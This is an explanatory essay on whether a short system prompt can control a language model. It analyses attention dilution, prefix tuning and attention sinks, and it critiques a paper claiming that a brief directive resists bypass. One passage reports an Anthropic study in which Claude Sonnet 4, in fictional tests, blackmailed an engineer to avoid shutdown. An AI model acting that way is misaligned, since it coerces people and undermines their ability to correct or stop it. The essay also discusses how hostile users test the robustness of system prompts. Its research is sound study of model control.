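# Whether attention to a short system prompt can reliably control a language model

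## The claim, and how a system prompt enters a language model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set how a language model should behave. It can be one line ("Answer only in French") or several pages of rules about tone, safety and the use of tools. Companies that build products on a model such as ChatGPT or Claude rely heavily on system prompts because a developer can rewrite one in minutes and the model's behaviour changes at once, while changing the model itself takes further training.

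Some people argue that a directive of a few words controls a language model better than a long document does. Their argument relies on attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier text when it produces the next word. They claim that a short text at the very start receives a great deal of attention at every step, so it shapes everything the model writes and is hard for a hostile user to get around. Judging this argument requires knowing where the system prompt sits when a model runs and what attention computes.

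### From a chat to one sequence of tokens

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In a chat, the software joins all the messages into one long sequence before the model receives them. It also inserts role tags, special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is.

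Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, gives an example in its *Chat templates* documentation. The system message tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives a system tag, the pirate sentence, an end marker, a user tag, the question, another end marker, and finally a tag that opens the assistant's turn. It continues the sequence with a reply in pirate dialect that advises against eating any helicopters. Without the last tag, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

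The tags work because of training. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations formatted with particular tags. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different tags, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones would make either model drastically worse. *Templates for Chat Models*, an older edition of the same page, states that the architecture has no special handling for roles. A system prompt is therefore a stretch of tokens near the start of the same sequence as the rest of the input. Any special standing it has comes from training, including the instruction hierarchy, the trained rule that system instructions outrank those of users.

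A developer's system prompt does not always come first in the context. In its guide to the Harmony format for its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people would call the system prompt goes into the developer message. This follows OpenAI's own system message, which gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and the amount of reasoning to do. A developer can use the prompt to describe the exact format that answers should have, but OpenAI warns that this only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the developer has to enforce it while the model picks its tokens, by blocking every token that would break it.

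### What one attention head computes

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises this list in a series of layers. For each revision, a component reads the current numbers at a position, computes something and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which all the components of a model exchange information.

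Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. Take the latest position in the sequence and call it i. A head multiplies the representation at i by a learned matrix, which gives a query vector, q(i). For each position j up to and including i, it multiplies the representation there by two other learned matrices. One gives a key vector, k(j), for comparison with the query. The other gives a value vector, v(j), the information that position j will supply. The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each list. The result is the attention logit, a raw score:

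s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only at the expense of the others. Suppose the context holds three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds everything up:

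o(i) = a(i, 1) v(1) + a(i, 2) v(2) + … + a(i, i) v(i)

One more learned matrix brings this sum to the right size, and the model adds it to the residual stream at position i.

A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds all their outputs to the stream. A feed-forward block follows the heads in each layer and transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the stream at position i equals the original vector for that token plus everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks have added there. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from this total. Barez and colleagues note that heads mostly route and combine information across positions, whereas feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. A good part of the computation that determines the next word therefore happens in blocks that have no attention weights.

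The sums above stop at position i because, in language models of this kind, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes this causal condition in the formula for every head. Nothing the user types can therefore change the vectors that the model computes for the system prompt's tokens, since those tokens come first. Every later position can also read those vectors, in every layer, for as long as the prompt stays in the context. Both facts favour the case for a short opening directive, but the second is equally true of any other token in the context, including those in a user's tenth message.

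### The argument for a short directive

Kit Malthaner's *Generative Origin Alignment*, an informal paper from February 2026, makes the case most explicitly. It proposes starting the context with one sentence, "Guard growth and ease pain." (The paper counts six words, but there are five.) Malthaner compares this directive of about eight tokens with constitutional documents of a thousand tokens or more, and argues roughly as follows.

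1. A model spreads its attention over all the tokens in its context, so a directive with fewer tokens gets more attention for each of them.
2. Tokens that stand early in the context, and that heads attend to in layer after layer, affect every token the model generates.
3. A directive in that position therefore shapes the text while it forms, whereas a filter inspects the text afterwards.
4. For that reason a short directive resists bypass better than a long constitution.

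To illustrate the conclusion, Malthaner compares output filters to a fence around a field, which people can get past by climbing it or distracting the guard. Malthaner compares the directive to the field's soil, because no plant can "un-grow from soil".

According to the abstract, the directive "empirically outperforms" longer frameworks, but the paper contains no measurements. It reports no attention weights or attack success rate (the percentage of hostile attempts that make a model do what the attacker wants), and it describes no trial comparing the directive with a longer text on the same requests. The claim therefore rests on the paper's reasoning, which has some gaps that are apparent even without an experiment.

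Malthaner's idea of an "origin" refers to two positions at opposite ends of the sequence. It is first a generative centre, the position from which the model generates text and to which the heads return the information they gather. In the computation described above, that is the last position. A few lines later, under the name "home position", it refers to tokens early in the context, where the directive is. Heads at the last position read from the directive, among other tokens, but the next token is computed at the last position. The model does generate "through" the directive, as Malthaner puts it, but only in the sense that it generates through everything else in its context, including a hostile user's message.

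The claim also treats contributing to an output as constraining it. Every value vector with a non-zero weight contributes to the sum, but a contribution doesn't necessarily rule out any outcome. In the field analogy, plants grow only from the soil, whereas in a conversation the directive supplies a few tokens among hundreds or thousands, and the user supplies many of the rest.

Malthaner also misstates the point about brevity by claiming that attention weight per token is inversely proportional to the length of the context. The context includes the whole conversation, so once the conversation has grown, shortening the directive hardly shortens the context. The inverse proportion holds only for the average weight per token, since softmax can give one token most of the weight and its neighbour almost none, depending on how well their keys match the query.

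### Training on a constitution and prompting with one

Malthaner's comparison also depends on an error of fact. The paper puts four things under the heading of output-layer safety: Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback, red-teaming, and classifiers that moderate content. In all of them, on this account, the model generates freely and a second process then judges the result. That is a fair description of moderation classifiers. Red-teaming is a way of searching for failures, by attacking a model on purpose. The other two are training methods, and what they change is the model's weights, the numbers in the learned matrices. (These weights are a different thing from attention weights, which the model computes afresh at every step.)

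In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to imitate people's ratings. According to an O'Reilly article on the method, the reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The finished language model can run without the reward model.

Constitutional AI replaces part of the human feedback with written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which introduced the method, describes two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, then criticises and revises its answers, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the revisions. In the second, that model writes pairs of responses, and an AI judges which response in each pair fits the principles better. These judgements,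 mixed with human ones about helpfulness, train a preference model, which the researchers then use to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning. The AI judge may be the source of the confusion, but it evaluates training examples and does not screen the finished model's responses to users.

Anthropic uses its constitution of January 2026 to train its Claude models, rather than as a filter or a long prompt. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values and character that the company wants the models to have, and write that they aim to stabilise this character "via training on documents like this one". Anthropic uses the text at various stages of training, and Claude models draw on it to write training data, such as conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.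 The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. He also recounts how Richard Weiss, late in 2025, got that model to recite a long document about its own values that was not in its system prompt. Askell confirmed that the document was part of training.

A constitution that acts through the weights takes up no room in the context and doesn't compete with other tokens for attention, so its length, even at 35,000 tokens, doesn't dilute attention. Like a short directive, it can also shape text as the model writes it, because training changes the feed-forward blocks and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and the model uses all of these to generate every token. If generating through a principle is better than checking against it, a trained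 constitution has that advantage at least as fully as a sentence in the prompt does.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that used both prompting and training. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where a model could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. It acted unethically in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had declined a similar opportunity reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, and deleted those instructions before training on the transcripts. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%, although the fine-tuned model never saw the instructions.

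The added prompt text drew out responses in which the assistant reasoned about its values, and these made better training material. After fine-tuning, the model kept the benefit without the text in its context. The 3% figure calls for caution because the training scenarios resembled the test scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such gains may not extend to unfamiliar situations. In a separate run without that resemblance, fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is still far from reliable control, so the result doesn't show that training has solved the problem that prompting leaves open.

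Comparing a short directive with a long constitution can mean two things. If both texts are in the context, they compete for attention, and the point about brevity at least applies. If the constitution has been trained into the weights, it doesn't compete with the directive for attention, and a developer can use both. Most developers do, since nearly every commercial chatbot has had safety training before anyone writes a system prompt for it. This makes casual tests of a directive hard to interpret. When a chatbot with "Guard growth and ease pain" in its prompt declines to help with something dangerous, the refusal may come entirely from its safety training. Finding out whether the directive mattered requires giving the same model the same request without it.

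### Attention share, influence and robustness

In the narrower comparison, where both texts are in the context, the argument conflates how much attention the directive receives, how much it affects the output, and how hard it is to defeat. These are separate quantities, and researchers measure each in its own way.

The attention share is the sum of the attention weights on all the tokens of the system prompt, for one head at one step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, define it in this way. For a prompt of n tokens and a model at step t, it is

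π(t) = a(t, 1) + a(t, 2) + … + a(t, n)

A model computes attention separately in each head, so no single number describes how much attention it gives its prompt. LLaMA2-7B, the model in which Li and colleagues tracked the prompt's share of attention, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 shares for every token it writes. The argument about brevity concerns a different measure, the weight per token. A text can have a high share and a low weight per token, or the reverse.

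A token's influence is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the token or what it supplies. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest test, which is to delete the token, run the model again and measure how much the probability of a given next word changes. If it does not change, the token had no influence on that word, whatever its attention weight. They also point out that weights alone mislead because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the first two tokens, with weights of 0.67 and 0.24, are the system prompt, and the third, with a weight of 0.09, is the user's. If the prompt's value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2) and the user's is (5, 5), the head's output is about (0.52, 0.50), and the user's token contributes 0.45 to each number. The prompt receives 91% of the attention but supplies only a little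 more than a tenth of the output. Something similar happens in real models with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention weight but contribute little content.

Robustness is how well the behaviour holds up when somebody is trying to break it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, and the hardest version of the test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence in place. High influence on ordinary requests does not establish robustness, because ordinary requests are not representative of what an attacker will try. An attacker can search through thousands of wordings and needs only one that works. The pirate prompt has high influence, since removing it would change the entire answer about helicopters, but the example doesn't show whether a user who badly wanted plain English could get it.

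## How much attention a short prompt can hold

The share of one head's attention that goes to a system prompt at one step depends on the number of tokens in the prompt, the number of other tokens in the context, and the gap between the two groups' attention logits. A directive of a few words can receive a large share in a short exchange if its logits are much higher than those of the other tokens. As the context grows, that gap must widen to maintain the same share.

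### The share formula

Suppose the prompt has k tokens and the rest of the context has n. Give every other token the same logit, s, and every prompt token a logit of s + D, where D is the prompt's logit advantage. In the softmax total, the prompt contributes k·exp(s + D) and the other tokens contribute n·exp(s). The factor exp(s) cancels, which leaves

share = k·exp(D) / (k·exp(D) + n)

Logits in a real head are far from equal. The formula still holds exactly if exp(D) is the average exponentiated logit of the prompt's tokens divided by the average for the other tokens. D then varies between heads and from step to step. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio exp(D) to explain why a short control text has less effect on a long output.

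Malthaner's directive has about eight tokens. With k = 8, the formula gives these shares:

| Logit advantage D | 1,000 other tokens | 10,000 other tokens | 100,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 13.8% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 70.5% | 19.3% |

An advantage of 3 gives each prompt token about 20 times the weight of another token. The prompt then receives 13.8% of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.16% when there are 100,000, roughly the length of a novel.

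The prompt holds half the attention when its term equals that of the other tokens, so k·exp(D) = n and D = ln(n/k). D is about 4.8 for 1,000 other tokens and 9.4 for 100,000. Yang and colleagues add almost exactly this quantity to a prefix's logits to hold its share near one half. Each tenfold growth of the context raises the required advantage by only 2.3, so a head whose queries match the directive's keys very strongly could keep giving it a lot of weight in a long context. Whether heads do this depends on how far apart the logits in trained models are.

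### Dilution as the context grows

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two of Google's open models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the difference between the highest and lowest logits in every head. This spread averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. A prompt's logit advantage cannot exceed the spread, and equals it only if every prompt token has the highest logit and every other token has the lowest. So in a head with Gemma 2B's average spread, an eight-token prompt could hold at most 70% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, and at most 2.3% among 100,000.

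Those ceilings are for an average head. In Gemma 7B the spread ranged from 0.09 to 32.74 across heads, so at least one head far exceeded the 9.4 needed for half the attention among 100,000 tokens. The figures also come from a single file, and the spread may widen in longer contexts simply because more logits make extreme values more likely.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that dilution is unavoidable as the text grows. Suppose all logits lie between m and M, and let N be the total number of tokens. Any one token's exponentiated logit is at most exp(M), and the sum over all N tokens is at least N·exp(m), so no weight can exceed exp(M − m)/N. By the same reasoning, each weight is at least exp(m − M)/N, so every weight must shrink roughly as 1/N. The limits m and M exist because the model's vocabulary is finite, its layers are continuous functions, and attention only takes weighted averages,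 which together keep the vectors within a fixed range however long the text becomes.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. The bound guarantees that every weight is below 1% only after about 30,000 tokens when the spread is 5.69, and only after more than 10,000 trillion, far more than any real context holds, when it is 32.74. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026), which gives the same limits for softmax, notes that a bound of this kind is informative only when the context is much longer than the exponential of the spread. The theorem therefore rules out a directive keeping its share of attention however long the context grows, but it doesn't rule out a few heads attending strongly to the directive throughout a real conversation.

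Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that, for fixed logits, adding any token to a softmax lowers the weight of every token already there, whatever the context length. Even irrelevant tokens take some weight, because an exponential is never zero.

Measured attention weights broadly follow the share formula. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the weight of a single target token among L tokens as 1/(1 + (L − 1)r), where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. This is the share formula with k = 1 and r = exp(−D). With r held constant, the equation fit the measured weights with an R² between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit.

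Yang and colleagues tested something closer to a system prompt. They put short control texts such as "Very positive:" before the input to GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and in other runs used trained vectors instead of words. The total attention on the prefix fell at each step of generation, roughly as A/(t + B), where t is the step and A and B are constants. The prefix's effect also weakened. With Air-Decoding, a method that amplifies the effect of such prefixes, the relevance score for the requested sentiment fell from 92% in the first half of 512-token outputs to 75% in the second half.

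Yang and colleagues consider dilution a key cause of this loss of control. Attention and control do decline together, but a small model's text may wander for other reasons. When they used the prefix without amplification, attention to it fell a great deal between 64 and 512 tokens, but the share of outputs with the requested sentiment fell only from 67.5% to 64.6%.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output. If the added tokens have value vectors close to zero, the head's sum gets shorter but keeps its direction, and the normalisation step between operations can restore its length. In a large model, this probably corrects only part of the dilution, because the head's output is added to a residual stream with much else in it, and normalising the whole stream doesn't restore the head's share.

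An attention sink can reduce the prompt's share further. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) considers a sink that takes half of the attention at any length, and notes that this does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand. If the sink lies outside the directive, for example on a marker that opens the text, the share formula applies only to the remaining half, and the 13.8% in the table becomes 6.9%.

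Model builders can also change the softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies every logit by c·ln N, where N is the size of the context and c is a tuned constant. An advantage of D then becomes c·D·ln N, and the prompt's term in the formula becomes k·N^(cD), which keeps pace with the context as long as cD is at least 1. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Their model reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of only 64. Dilution is thus a consequence of ordinary softmax, and future models may have less of it, but shortening a system prompt doesn't change the softmax.

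### Short prompts against long ones

One way to test Malthaner's premise about brevity is to place an 8-token directive and a 1,000-token constitution, in turn, before the same 1,000 other tokens, with no logit advantage for either. The constitution receives 1,000/2,000, or 50%, of the attention, and the directive receives 8/1,008, or 0.8%. Each directive token gets 0.099% and each constitution token gets 0.05%, so the directive receives about twice as much attention per token but about one sixty-third as much in total. With 100,000 other tokens, the directive's per-token advantage falls to 1%, while the constitution still receives more than 120 times as much attention in total.

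The prompt's total attention weight matters more than its weight per token, because a head adds up the weighted value vectors of all the prompt's tokens. If a prompt is cut from 1,000 tokens to 8, doubling the weight on each remaining token does not make up for the 992 lost, unless those 8 each carry far more useful information.

A higher logit advantage increases the gain per token. With D = 3 for both texts and 1,000 other tokens in each context, a token of the directive gets about 18 times as much attention as a token of the constitution, because the constitution's tokens compete mostly with one another. The constitution as a whole still gets 95% of the attention in its context, while the directive gets 13.8% in its own.

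A short prompt could still get more total attention than a long one if its tokens had a higher logit advantage. To match a 1,000-token text, each token of an 8-token prompt needs an extra ln(1,000/8), or 4.8, which is most of the average spread in the Gemma models. Short prompts might plausibly have some extra advantage. A constitution covers many situations, so most of its sentences have little to do with any given request and may get low logits, whereas all of a well-chosen directive may be relevant.

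A fairer comparison puts the same 8-token directive, with D = 3, inside the constitution and gives the other 992 tokens no advantage. With 1,000 tokens of conversation, the directive gets 7.5% of the attention inside the constitution and nearly twice that, 13.8%, on its own. With 100,000 tokens of conversation, it gets 0.16% either way. Shortening the prompt helps by removing competing text, so it makes a noticeable difference only when that text is a large part of the context.

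No published study seems to have compared the logit advantage per token of short and long prompts. The closest evidence comes from prefix tuning, in which developers freeze a model's weights and train a few vectors that supply extra keys and values at the start of the context in every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that performance improved with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for describing tables in words, then dropped slightly. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of trainable parameters, so it is weak evidence about written prompts. It does show that the best length depends on the task and that the shortest prefix was not best for either task.

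### What happens to the rest of the head's output

The attention share also determines how a prompt changes the weights of all the other tokens. Write Z(P) for the sum of the exponentiated logits of the prompt's tokens and Z(R) for the same sum over the rest. The share, usually written λ in this literature, is Z(P)/(Z(P) + Z(R)). Without the prompt, another token with logit s would have a weight of exp(s)/Z(R). With the prompt, its weight is exp(s)/(Z(P) + Z(R)), which is 1 − λ times as large. In the same way, each prompt token has λ times the weight it would have if the prompt were the only text. Multiplying by the value vectors and adding up gives

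output = (1 − λ)·(output without the prompt) + λ·(output of the prompt alone)

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this identity for prefix tuning. The algebra doesn't depend on how the prefix was produced, so it also holds for a written system prompt. Suppose a head gives two user tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 without a prompt. A prompt that takes 13.8% of the head's attention reduces them to about 0.52 and 0.34, but the first token still gets one and a half times as much as the second.

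*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that, within a layer, a prefix takes attention from all the other tokens in equal proportion and cannot move a head's attention from one of them to another. If a head attends mostly to the polite opening of a dangerous request, a safety directive cannot redirect it to the dangerous part in the same layer. The directive can only mix in its own contribution, and a prefix of one token always contributes the same vector, scaled by λ. A prefix of k tokens can contribute different mixtures of k value vectors, so in principle a longer prompt can push the output in more directions. Petrov and colleagues found, however, that the mixture varied little with trained prefixes, because the distribution of attention within the prefix stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

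A small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order illustrates the restriction. Fine-tuning all its weights taught its attention head to attend to the larger numbers first, so the model sorted in descending order. With a trained prefix instead, the head kept attending to the zeros, and the output was not sorted at all. The restriction also held in the first layer of LLaMA, a much larger model, where a prefix left the relative attention weights of the other tokens unchanged.

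Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prompt can draw out and combine skills a model already has, but may fail to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. This limit matters less for a behavioural directive than for sorting, because a chatbot that can already tell helpful advice from harmful advice needs no new skill to follow "Guard growth and ease pain".

The identity applies to any group of tokens in the context, not just those that come first. A user's message, for example, has its own λ and pushes the output towards its own value vectors. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, editing the vector of a token already in the context can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on one layer's attention output.

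### Why the identity holds for one layer only

The identity holds when adding or removing the prompt doesn't change the logits and value vectors of the other tokens. This is true in the first layer, where the vectors for the user's tokens come straight from the vocabulary. But the heads in that layer add information from the prompt to the residual stream at every later position. The second layer then computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vectors, so the logits between the user's tokens can change.

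A small change in logits can reverse a head's preference between two tokens. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to a logit gap of about 0.4. If the information that the prompt added in the first layer raises the second token's logit by 1 in the second layer, the two tokens' weights, taken by themselves, become about 0.36 and 0.64. The prompt could not have caused this reversal directly within either layer.

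*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates the identity with this restriction made explicit. It describes a prefix as a parallel branch with a gate, where λ sets how far the gate is open. The ratios between the other tokens' weights stay the same as those the layer would compute from the same inputs without the prefix. These ratios match the original model's only in the lowest layer that has a prefix. The restriction doesn't prove that any behavior is impossible for the network as a whole, and the paper cites later work by Petrov's group in which prefix tuning can make a pretrained transformer approximate any function in a very broad class. That result concerns the best possible prefix, and eight-token English sentences are a far smaller set to choose from.

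Experiments on larger models confirm that attention patterns do change. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They took the attention weights in the model's final layer, removed those on the prefix, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This would have restored the original pattern exactly if the identity held across the whole network, but the result differed considerably from the original.

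In a second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, longer prefixes altered the internal state more. Vectors in the model's 18th layer were compared with those of the untouched model on a similarity scale where 1 means no difference. Prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions scored 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80. This is an indirect measure because it compares the vectors that attention helps to produce, not the attention weights themselves. It also covers only one layer of one fairly small model.

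Larger changes to the model's internal state did not bring better results. On a task of sorting encyclopaedia abstracts into categories, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 61.3% accuracy with a trained prefix and 90.1% with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights. LoRA scored above 0.99 on the same similarity scale in Qwen, so it changed the internal state much less than a prefix did. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to competition inside softmax. λ increases with the length of the prefix relative to the input. When λ is large, the model responds less to what the particular input contains, and when it is small, the prefix has little effect.

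Because tokens compete for attention, a system prompt can also get too much of it. If a directive took 90% of the attention in every head, only 10% would be left for the user's question, too little for the model to answer it well.

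## Why a large attention weight can mean little influence

A system prompt can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute very little to the head's output, because the output also depends on the length and direction of the value vectors. The mismatch between attention weight and contribution is greatest at the very start of the context, where system prompts usually appear.

### Weight, length and direction

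Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give a formula for the part of the output that each token supplies. Let a be the token's attention weight, v its value vector and o the output. (They take v after the head's last matrix has converted it to the size of the residual stream.) The token's contribution weight is

c = a × (|v| / |o|) × cos(o, v)

Here |v| and |o| are the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The product measures how much of the weighted vector lies along the output, as a fraction of the output's length. Contribution weights therefore add up to 1 over all tokens, just as attention weights do, but a token's contribution weight is negative when the cosine is negative.

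Suppose a head attends to two tokens. Token A has a weight of 0.8 and the value vector (0.1, 0). Token B has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (0, 2). The output is (0.08, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.408.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 4% |
| B | 0.2 | 4.90 | 0.981 | 96% |

A receives 80% of the attention but contributes only about 4% of the output. The difference in vector length explains only part of this. After weighting, A's vector is still a fifth as long as B's, but it is almost at right angles to the output, so it adds little to it.

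If A's vector is instead (0, −0.1), it points in the opposite direction to B's. The output becomes (0, 0.32), with A contributing −25% and B 125%. Although A gets 80% of the attention, it only makes the output a fifth shorter than B's contribution alone.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the three factors are only weakly related. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a correlation of −0.29 between attention weight and relative length, so tokens with more attention tended to have somewhat shorter vectors. Attention still matters a good deal for tokens after the first one in the context, where attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution, and attention weight multiplied by the cosine accounted for 83%. For the first token, attention weight alone accounted for only 8%.

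### Testing the measures by removing tokens

The formula describes what a token supplies to the attention output of one layer, and later layers could cancel or ignore it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore checked whether tokens with high contribution weights matter to the model's predictions. They used four models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) and two datasets, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. In every head they ranked the tokens by four measures:

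1. the attention weight alone;
2. the attention weight times the length of the value vector;
3. the second measure divided by the length of the layer's output;
4. the contribution weight, ignoring its sign, which adds direction.

They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so if the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked tokens should raise it a lot. In a second test they removed the bottom-ranked tokens, which should raise perplexity only a little if the ranking is good.

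Contribution weights did best and raw attention weights did worst, and adding direction brought the largest single improvement. In another test, on LLaMA-3.1-8B with question-answering tasks such as MMLU, more tokens could be dropped without lowering the model's accuracy when they were selected by contribution weight.

These results exclude attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone also allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. The test ranks a method higher if its deletions do more damage, so by that standard the collapse favours raw attention. The researchers treat it instead as a distortion, since sinks carry no meaning. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the words that matter, but the collapse also shows that a model can depend on a token without depending on its meaning. This is crucial for a system prompt,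 because a developer wants the meaning of the words to have the effect.

### Why attention collects on the first token

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to a special token that marks the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

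One cause is softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant to that head. Many heads do a narrow job that most positions don't need. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

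The first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it, and because it looks nearly the same to the model in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it whatever text follows.
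2. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously, and a few entries become larger than normal by several orders of magnitude.
3. The next block rescales its input to a standard length. The few huge entries crowd out all the others, and what remains is almost the same vector in every text.
4. The token's key is therefore almost constant too, and in many heads the queries match it better than they match any other key.

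The first token's meaning has little to do with this. Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position and checked whether the huge entries appeared. In Llama 3 8B, they appeared for 127,956 of 128,256 tokens, but the same tokens rarely produced them in later positions. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) adds that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens. It also reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps around layer 2, the same layer where the token's vector suddenly grows.

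A sink has to have a short value vector if attending to it is to change little. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out the reason, which is that a sum of vectors can never be longer than the sum of their lengths:

|o| ≤ a(1)|v(1)| + a(2)|v(2)| + …

If a sink receives 90% of the attention but its value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length 1, the output has length at most 0.19. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the typical sink vector in the models it examined was between 5% and 30% as long as an ordinary value vector in the same head, and pointed slightly away from the others.

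Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help a deep model keep its tokens distinct. Each layer mixes information between positions, and without sinks the vectors would become too alike to be useful after many layers. The researchers changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker.

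Models don't need sinks to switch a head off if they have another way to do it. Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch, some with an added gate that can shrink each head's output depending on the input. With the gate, the proportion of strong sinks fell from 46% to about 5%, and perplexity did not get worse. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) presents a proof that softmax transformers need sinks for tasks in which a head must act only when a trigger appears. The two results need not conflict, since the gate does the job that a sink does in an ordinary softmax model.

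### Whether sinks are passive

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink actively suppresses information, whereas most of this work treats it as a place to put unneeded attention, with no effect of its own. On their account, a head always gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens. The value vectors of these tokens share a common direction, so they add up to a drift, and the sink's opposed vector cancels some of it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' vectors had about +0.2 with one another.

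To test this, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30. If the sink were idle, this should have made no difference, but perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank.

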